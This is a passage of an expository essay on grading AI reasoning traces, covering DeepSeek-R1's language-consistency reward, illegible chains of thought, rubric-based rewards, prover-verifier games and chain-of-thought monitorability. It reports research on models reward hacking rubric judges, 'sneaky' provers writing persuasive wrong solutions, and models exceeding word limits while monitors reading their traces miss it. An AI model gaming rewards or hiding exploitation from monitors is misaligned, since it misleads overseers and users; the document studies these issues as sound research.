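These cases don't justify extra credit for unfamiliar arguments. Move 37 and the 2026 proofs are famous because a check vindicated them, and nobody keeps a list of the strange moves and arguments that were wrong. Models that grade proofs have already accepted unfamiliar false claims because the claims looked rigorous. But if only 5 strange arguments in 100 were sound, a grader who failed all of them would be right 95 per cent of the time and still reject every sound one. The time a reader needs also varies widely, from ten seconds for Fan Hui to years for Fortnow. A rubric could avoid some of these wrongful rejections by offering a "can't assess yet" mark, separate from a low score, which sends the argument to another reader or gives the same reader more time.

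## Requiring readable language: DeepSeek-R1

Rubrics for human reasoning, such as Hoffmann and Catrambone's checklist, usually include clarity as a criterion. If a model's reasoning trace mixes English and Chinese, a grader can have it translated, or the developer can train the model to keep to one language. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1, released in January 2025, this way and measured some of the drawbacks.

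### How the languages got mixed

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of the model, begins with an earlier one, R1-Zero. The developers gave R1-Zero no human examples of reasoning because they suspected that human patterns would limit what it could discover. They rewarded it equally for answering correctly and for following the required format, which put its reasoning between two markers. During training, its accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. But its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, the two main languages of the text it had learned from.

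Nothing in the reward depended on language, but the training method could still spread the habit. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and each attempt's reward *r* became an "advantage" relative to the group:

advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. (The format reward is the same for all 16.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes everything in the correct attempts more likely, including any switch into Chinese, whether or not the switch helped.

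### The language-consistency reward

For R1, the developers first collected R1-Zero traces that were readable and had correct answers. People rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more and translated mixed traces into the language of the question, and people checked the results. After R1 had learned from these examples, reinforcement learning began again with an extra reward:

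language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

The sentence "The discount comes first, 所以 we subtract the voucher last" has ten words, nine of them English (所以 means "so"). If the question was in English, the reward is 0.9, and if it was in Chinese, 0.1. For an English question, English nonsense gets 1, as does the false statement "25 per cent of £80 is £15". The formula is an easily computed proxy for readability and doesn't measure whether the words make sense.

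The developers added this number to the rest of the reward. A correct answer earns 1, so a wrong answer in perfect English can't score higher than a correct one in mixed language. But if all 16 attempts are correct, or all are wrong, their rewards differ only in the language score, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even small differences. The pressure towards one language is therefore strongest on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

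### What the reward cost

To find out whether the language reward hurt performance, the developers trained a model with and without it. The supplement to the *Nature* version of their paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), reports that language consistency in the traces stayed stable with the reward and gradually declined without it. With the reward, the model performed comparably in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. The developers accepted this loss because people prefer readable traces.

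They ran this comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, much smaller than R1, and give the results as charts without exact figures. The consistency chart runs only from 0.86 to 1, so even the model without the reward wrote mostly in one language. A small drop on one coding benchmark doesn't prove that consistency made R1 itself reason worse, though later papers often cite the result as proof of this.

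### Forcing a model to stay in Chinese

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect more directly in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. They first counted how often models switched languages while solving 500 mathematics problems written in Chinese.

| Model | Training after the base model | Problems with a switch | Text not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human examples and preferences | 8.8% | 0.23% |
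| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes rewards for correct answers | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Includes rewards for correct answers | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Human examples and preferences | 8.4% | 0.08% |
| R1-Zero | Rewards for correct answers and format | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| R1 | Includes the language reward | 27.1% | 0.38% |

Models trained on correct answers mixed languages more, as DeepSeek's account would suggest. But R1 switched languages on more problems than R1-Zero, the opposite of what DeepSeek reported. Li and colleagues suspect their own settings caused this, since they always took the model's most probable next word. The two measures also rank the models differently, because R1-Zero switched less often but wrote more in the other language when it did. R1's occasional English words would barely lower its reward, which would still be about 0.996.

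The researchers then blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from writing any English words when answering Chinese questions. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, a statistically significant drop. On fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, however, the Chinese-only version scored higher than the unrestricted one. The model had probably seen many such questions in Chinese, and switching to English lowered its accuracy on them.

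Some switches have an obvious use. The model wrote "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero, where one of the Chinese equivalents can also mean "meaningless". Other switches look like a sign of trouble, because the model sometimes changed language altogether when it was stuck, and often failed anyway. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether a switch would help, then used it to block or force switches. This raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the mathematics problems and 2.9 on the exam questions, though the gains varied a lot between random splits of the data.

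The 5.6-point drop is probably an upper estimate of how much consistency reduces this model's performance. Blocking words prevents a model from reasoning as it usually does without training it to reason differently, and the researchers acknowledge that this may reduce performance by itself. A reward applied during training lets the model adapt.

### What the 2026 studies add

Several studies from 2026 find that requiring a model to reason in a particular language lowers its accuracy, though by varying amounts. *LANG* (2026) reports that prompting a small Qwen model raised its language consistency on one benchmark from 23.3 to 85.1 per cent, with an 11.3 per cent drop in accuracy. It also describes a method, using hints in several languages, that eased this trade-off. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026), a reward for matching the question's language also lowered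 accuracy, especially in languages with little training text. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) found a smaller gap in accuracy than earlier work after sustained training in the language of the question. The loss therefore seems to come largely from making a model work in a language it knows less well.

In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) analysed about 7,000 traces from 17 models to see which kinds of language mixing are associated with correct answers, controlling for differences between models, languages and questions. Switches that used words with the right meaning were associated with correct answers, and irregular bursts of switching with wrong ones. How natural the mixed text sounded was not significantly related to correctness. Traces for Burmese questions, for example, were fluent but often used the wrong words. However, a language model rated the traces, and its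 fluency scores correlated only moderately (0.45) with human ones, so the study could have missed a weak effect of fluency.

A model's reasoning can also pass a language check without being readable. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines a method called M-Thinker, which combines a yes-or-no language check with a reward from a stronger judge model. One of M-Thinker's Thai traces consists of Thai fragments, broken formulas and bits of Chinese and English. It contains enough Thai to pass the check, but a Thai reader would get little from it.

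### Traces that nobody can read

Text that makes no sense in any language is a worse problem than text that mixes languages. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) had GPT-4o score traces for illegibility, with higher scores for text that was harder to follow. A comment under the LessWrong essay *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes average scores of 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1, 3.78 for QwQ and about 3.3 for smaller models trained on R1's output. If these figures are right, DeepSeek's efforts made R1 barely more readable than R1-Zero.

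Jose also had models answer using only the legible parts of their traces. Accuracy fell, which suggested that the models were getting some use out of the illegible parts. But when Jose sampled 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legibility correlated very little with correctness overall. The more legible attempts did better on many questions and worse on many others.

The results for R1 have not held up well. R1's weights are public, so many companies run it. Jose had sent his requests to one called Targon. The blogger nostalgebraist reran the test through another, Novita, and published the results in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. Both runs used 100 graduate-level science questions, with three attempts at each and no answer options.

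| | Targon (Jose) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Targon's version was both less readable and less accurate, so the most likely explanation is a fault in how the company ran the model. On the questions where Targon's traces were least legible, 78 per cent of its answers were wrong, compared with 48 per cent of Novita's. Novita's error rate on those questions was also well above its average, so the garbled text had appeared mostly on hard questions. Jose replied that the rerun was "pretty convincing" and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose had also heard that the grader gave some poor scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible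 reasoning?* likewise describes trouble reproducing illegible traces in open models, and limits to using a language model to detect them.

Jose still defends part of the argument. Garbled text could be worse than clear text but better than no text, and the rerun doesn't rule this out. The test with only the legible parts doesn't settle the question either, because deleting a garbled passage also deletes any correct calculation inside it. Shuffled traces for word problems similarly still contained useful steps.

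### Useful work or by-product?

A developer who forbids unreadable text gives up some accuracy if that text helps the model reach correct answers, but loses little if it is a by-product of training.

*The unintelligibility is ours* makes a good case that some odd text is a by-product. Its examples come from DeepSeek V3.2, a later model whose training penalised long traces. In logic puzzles about animals, the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". This saved no tokens, the units in which models read and write, although it looks like an efficient private code. "Dog" is one token while "Dg" is two, and one passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out. The occasional Chinese phrases contained errors of the kind people make when typing Chinese phonetically, with a character replaced by another that sounds the same. The model was apparently imitating people's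 hasty notes.

OpenAI's o3 is harder to explain this way, because it wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which don't resemble anyone's notes. A researcher who had studied o3's vocabulary argues in the comments that the repetition came almost entirely from safety training late in the process, and that o3 had already begun using ordinary words in new senses while it was being rewarded for correct answers. Other commenters reply that models from other companies are much easier to read, so o3's language may be a product of one company's training. DeepSeek's formula would give the phrase quoted above full marks, because every word in it is English.

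A newer OpenAI model provides evidence for both explanations. Apollo Research found that 0.55 per cent of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016 per cent for GPT-5, according to tests quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. According to a longer quotation in the comments on *The unintelligibility is ours*, the foreign words often made sense in their English sentences but were also more frequent when the model was stuck in repetitive loops.

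So far, the evidence that unusual text helps is strongest for foreign words with a clear meaning and weak for gibberish. A more direct test would be to translate the odd passages into plain English, put them back into the trace and let the model continue. If accuracy stayed the same, the model needed the content of those passages but not their original wording.

### Clear to whom, and for what?

Even a good measure of clarity would be a poor guide to correctness. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, define legibility by whether a weaker model can use a trace. They gave two small models the opening of a trace, let them finish the problem, and averaged their accuracy over openings of different lengths. Across 12 reasoning models, the more accurate ones tended to write slightly less useful traces (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B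 was the most accurate of the 12 but came eleventh on this measure. Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest traces but came seventh, so brevity didn't guarantee usefulness either.

A grader who wants to know whether reasoning is correct should therefore not deduct marks for mixed languages, and should grade the reasoning from a translation that keeps the model's mistakes.

Someone who has to read the trace has a different reason to ask for clarity. A safety reviewer looking for signs of misconduct can't use a trace she can't follow, even if the answer is right. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) takes this position for Greek users, for whom "the trace is the product", and treats an English trace as a defect. Such readers may reasonably accept a few more wrong answers if they can check the reasoning. The rubric should then record whether the trace is readable separately from whether the argument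 is good.

Many users read only the answer and its justification, and for them a developer need not control the language of the trace. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes a medical system, CURE-Med, that rewards language consistency only in the final answer. In either case, consistency has to be measured separately in the trace and in the answer. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one model answered Chinese mathematics problems in Chinese 77.6 per cent of the time at the easiest level and 13.9 per cent at the next, while its traces were seldom in Chinese at any level.

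Readability can also make a trace more convincing than its reasoning warrants. DeepSeek's developers wrote R1's training examples in the first person because users found that style more engaging, and R1 uses "I" more often than R1-Zero. They acknowledge in the *Nature* supplement that the style may lead users to trust the model too much, and that it reflects their own training choices, not a human-like intelligence.

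## When a reasoning score becomes a training reward

DeepSeek's language reward measured one simple feature of a trace. Developers also train models on scores from full rubrics, which can cover facts, reasons and safety. A rubric that is good for marking finished work can fail as a reward, because training changes what the model writes.

### One rubric, three uses

A grader can use the same rubric to inspect a finished trace, choose among several outputs, or reward a model during training. The grader's mistakes do the least damage in inspection and the most in training.

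Suppose a judge has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly passing any single bad argument. If a model writes 100 bad arguments and a program searches for one that the judge passes, the chance of finding one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, assuming that the judge's mistakes are independent. In training, a bad argument that the judge passes also earns a high reward, so the model becomes more likely to write others like it. The judge then makes more mistakes, even though the judge itself has not changed.

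*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts this as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in the scores tends to cancel out over many attempts, but a bias, such as favoring long or flattering answers, shifts scores in the same direction every time. A model can therefore raise its reward by exploiting the bias, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

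### A checklist as a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the company Scale AI, helped to establish rubric rewards. In its method, a strong model reads a question and a reference answer and writes a checklist for that question. The model in training then writes 16 responses. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, marks each response against the checklist, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely, as it did for R1.

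One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a deficit of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

Here are two invented responses. The short one is "His deficit is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. Give about 150 mEq in the first four hours." The full one adds his blood values, says they indicate severe acidosis, and explains why the first dose is only partial.

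| Checklist item, condensed | Class | Weight | Short | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses his weight and his blood values | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
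| Says what the base deficit indicates | Optional | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

The reward is the weight of the satisfied items divided by the weight of all the items, which is 5.3 here. The short response gets 3.6/5.3, or 0.68, and the full one gets 1. If the full response also said "There is no need to check his potassium", it would still get 1, although bicarbonate can lower potassium dangerously. A doctor who argued for treating the cause of the acidosis first and holding back the bicarbonate would fail the item on dosing, even if the argument was good.

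The judge can also read the whole checklist and give a single score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. Gunjal and colleagues compared it with judges given less information, using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Question and response only | 23.9% |
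| Also a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Also a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Also a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Also a rubric by human experts | 34.8% |

A rubric without a reference answer helped about as much as a reference answer without a rubric, which is encouraging for questions that have no answer key. In the main experiments, rubric rewards beat rewards from a judge given neither by up to 31 per cent in relative terms on HealthBench. But GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards and marked that test, so the trained model may partly have learned to write what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. On GPQA, whose multiple-choice questions have a key, the advantage was at most 7 per cent.

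A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, worked less well than a separate checklist for each question. Govier's three conditions are also a fixed list, so a developer who wanted to use them as a reward would probably have to rewrite them for each question, as Henselmans and colleagues' judge did with Walton's critical questions.

Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining the two outperformed using either alone. Kim and Yang's training result with TRACE likewise depended on a reward for correct answers.

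### What models learn from a checklist

A year later, three of the same researchers took part in a study of how the method fails. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models graded the same responses but did not affect the training. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured how many of the credits the model had just begun to earn on checklist items were rejected by all three panel models.

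| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21% throughout |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28% throughout |

When a judge with 83 per cent agreement was used as a training reward, it was soon giving most of its new medical credits for things the model hadn't done. The model's HealthBench score improved for 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain. The same level of agreement might be enough for someone who only wanted to inspect finished answers.

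The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size, which the short response about bicarbonate can illustrate. A judge may give credit for "weight and blood values" when the response gives only the weight. It may infer that the response explained the partial dose because the dose is plainly partial. It may also accept any remark about caution as the explanation. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions across the three groups.

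A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves things out. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answer on 78.4 per cent. On scales of 1 to 7, the trained model's scores rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

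The likely reason is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9 per cent rewarded being right or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. A checklist that covers every part of a conclusion helps students who forget half of it, but this model learned to address every part by making more claims, including more false ones.

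Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training set-up only once, and the panel consists of models that may share blind spots. The study also doesn't show that the balance of the rubrics caused the decline. Adding items on pitfalls may not be enough to fix the decline, since Gunjal and colleagues got the same score with and without such items. They suspect that models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter. Building a checklist from faults found in real arguments, as Hoffmann does, might produce better pitfall items.

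Other researchers are trying to make the reward harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) shows that poor answers can get full marks on model-written rubrics, and uses such cases to improve the rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) changes one line of the reward function so that a model can't keep succeeding with a simple template. Mahmoud and colleagues propose deciding when to stop training by measuring how likely the model would be to write the same answers without seeing the rubric as it does when it sees it. In their runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's score kept rising.

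### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had tried a different reward, without a rubric, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a large model, the *prover*, to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model, the *verifier*, could check.

In each round, the researchers first used an answer key to train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect solutions in its "sneaky" role. They used the sneaky solutions to train the next verifier, so tricks that had worked on earlier verifiers soon stopped working.

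In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution claims that 9 × 5 = 36. A later one gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Its multiplication is correct, but it misstates the problem by making Shawna five times as old as Aliya. As with the manatee problem, a reader who checked only the arithmetic would miss the mistake.

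The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to check each solution. For comparison, they trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it solved each problem in several ways and eventually wrote text that was largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on its solutions as on those from less heavily trained provers. The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to check as before training, but its accuracy rose only half as much. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the other. Researchers call this difference a *legibility tax*.

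Kirchner and colleagues also used the verifier to choose among outputs. Verifiers from later rounds more often picked a correct solution from sets in which half were correct. Training with a verifier as large as the prover made the prover accurate but hard to follow, and training became unstable when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover.

Another experiment rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was right. During the early rounds, the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20 per cent. Medium-sized verifiers learned to resist persuasive wrong answers over several rounds, but only because the researchers kept retraining them with an answer key. A developer who rewards moral arguments for satisfying a judge has no answer key with which to retrain the judge.

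These experiments used one set of easy problems and hurried readers, so they provide little evidence about how well a careful expert would assess a long argument. They do show that legibility can decline when it isn't rewarded. Ordinary reward models may not help, since Roytburg and colleagues found that scores from open-source reward models did not track how useful a trace was to a weaker model.

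### Why developers leave traces alone

Even if training can make solutions easier to check, most developers try not to reward clear, well-argued traces as well, because they want to use the traces to monitor the model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict something of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated on a task. In nearly all of OpenAI's tests, monitors that read the traces did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers.

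OpenAI compares the trace to a person's private thoughts, which nobody punishes. If the trace isn't punished, the model can write whatever helps it reach a good answer, and a monitor can learn something from reading it. Rewarding or penalizing the trace can make it less informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with contributors from several leading laboratories, calls monitorability a new and fragile opportunity. The Frontier Model Forum's industry brief, *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), advises developers, all else equal, not to train traces to "look nice". DeepSeek's language-consistency reward departs from this advice, though it concerns the form of a trace more than its content.

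Leaving the trace out of the reward doesn't guarantee that it stays informative. OpenAI saw no material decline over two of its large training runs, but Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026, *Monitorability as a Free Gift*) found that the result depends on the training data. They scored monitorability by multiplying the share of relevant cases that a monitor flagged by the share of other cases that it correctly did not flag, so 80 per cent and 90 per cent give a score of 0.72. Training two small models to follow detailed instructions raised the score by up to 0.17 in the first 300 steps. Training on mathematics raised it by 0.11, but it then fell by 0.04.

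Models that got better at their tasks did not reliably become more monitorable. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains in monitorability mainly to a narrower range of responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers depending more on the traces. A rise in monitorability is therefore weak evidence that traces have become more faithful.

### A flawed reward on outputs alone

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested what happens when the reward for the output is wrong and nobody grades the trace. In one of their three tasks, the instructions set a word limit but the reward went to responses that exceeded it. The models learned to exceed the limit, and a monitor reading their traces flagged on average only 18 per cent of the responses that did so.

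Yan and Hewitt then had another model compare outputs that had earned high and low rewards and describe what the reward seemed to favour. They trained the original models again, with this description in the prompt for half of the attempts. The monitor now flagged 85 per cent. The models still exploited the reward nearly as often (79 per cent of the time, down from 87), so this method mostly exposes the problem and does little to remove it. It also caused more false alarms about models trained on a correct reward.

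These rewards directly contradicted the instructions, which is a cruder fault than giving too much credit for completeness. But average monitorability stayed low when Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, so it can be low without an open contradiction. Developers who use rubric rewards therefore have a reason to worry about traces even if no grader reads them.

### When graders saw the traces by accident

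In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some graders could read the reasoning traces during part of the training of several models it had since released. The company shared an early draft of its account with outside researchers, who assessed it in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to the review, Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the traces in 8 per cent of training episodes for three of its models.

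Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI that serious harm was unlikely. Letting the graders see the traces had no easily measured effect on their scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood judged that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

Small effects are much harder to rule out. OpenAI had found that graders with and without the traces agreed about as often as graders with slightly different instructions. Redwood points out that different instructions might change 3 per cent of the verdicts, which would hide a 1 per cent effect of the traces. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of attempts. If the traces changed 1 per cent of those scores, and the whole training covered ten trillion tokens, the pressure would have reached

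0.015 × 0.01 × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens

That could be more training than most published experiments on the subject used. The real scale is a commercial secret. The monitorability score might also miss a change in something the model rarely writes.

OpenAI answered Redwood's most important questions by adding information to its account. Redwood still thought the evidence wouldn't convince a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively. Redwood also warned against focusing only on this kind of accident, because training on outputs can affect traces too.

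### Should overseers use rubrics?

Reviewers can still mark traces by a rubric after training, when the marks can't change the model. A rubric gives them a shared vocabulary for naming faults that someone else can check, such as "nothing supports the claim that the doctor tested his reactions", rather than just "this reasoning is weak". LMCA's raters could trace many of their disagreements to misreadings because they had scored correctness, clarity and strength separately. An auditor can also repeat the same audit on each new version of a model, and use several reviewers to average out their quirks.

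People affected by a decision could use the marks to appeal. Suppose a licensing authority follows a model's advice and takes away the licence of the father with dementia. If it publishes the criteria and the marks, his family can object that a reviewer accepted a report of one red light as proof of a pattern. If it publishes only a score of 0.8, they have nothing to dispute. Some appeals would deserve to succeed, since even the two judges in Henselmans and colleagues' study disagreed on about a tenth of the defences. But if a company encrypts the traces, as OpenAI does for GPT-5.4, the family can challenge only the justification.

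Rubrics can also lead overseers to mistake polish for soundness. The mistaken hospital note scored ten out of ten, and Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model won when judged by the rubric, even though it made more false claims. An overseer who sees only a high total score may look less closely than one who sees no score.

A more serious objection is that a score stops being independent evidence once a developer has trained on it, much as an exam stops measuring knowledge once students have practised on its questions. Mahmoud and colleagues found the decline in quality only because they had not used the panel or the rubric-free comparison in training. If developers used the judge trained on LMCA's ratings as a reward, they would need a separate test of whether their models argue better.

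This is a strong case against using the same rubric for training and auditing, and a weaker case against auditing with rubrics at all. An auditor can keep its criteria and judges from the developer, but this only partly protects the audit, because two rubrics for good arguments will have a lot in common, and a model that learned to satisfy one will probably do well on the other.

### Grading only the justification

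Developers could reward a well-argued justification, to give users an explanation they can check, and leave the trace ungraded for monitors. Kirchner and colleagues suggested this division in 2024 as a way to avoid the legibility tax, and Kim and Lee have now tried it. They trained one model, the solver, only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. They then froze it and trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them.

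| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so making the solutions checkable barely reduced accuracy. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the single model had to write its checkable solution without reasoning first, and Kim and Lee concede that this could be a main cause of its low score. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

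Freezing the solver and having a separate translator write the justification also keeps the reward for the justification from reaching the model that writes the trace. If one model writes both, that reward can still affect the trace, as Redwood warned and Yan and Hewitt's results suggest. The solver's own reward still has to be sound.

But a checkable justification may give reasons that the solver never considered. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it keeps the final answer, whether or not it reflects how the solver reached it. For example, a translator could defend a decision about the father by its consequences when the trace had relied on his independence. A grader could compare the translation with the trace and reward only the translator for keeping to the trace's reasons. The solver is frozen, so this reward would not affect its reasoning. Overseers would still need to read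 the trace itself. When OpenAI asked models follow-up questions about their behaviour, monitors learned less from the answers alone than from the answers and traces together.

The proposal is hardest to carry out for questions without an answer key. Kim and Lee's verifier learned from known answers which translations to reject. For the question about the father, the translator's reward would have to come from a rubric or a judge, and the translator could learn to list every consideration on the checklist, as Mahmoud and colleagues' model did. A developer could train the translator only on questions with known answers and hope that what it learns carries over to the others. Kirchner and colleagues thought this might work if the training covered many subjects, but they had tried only one.
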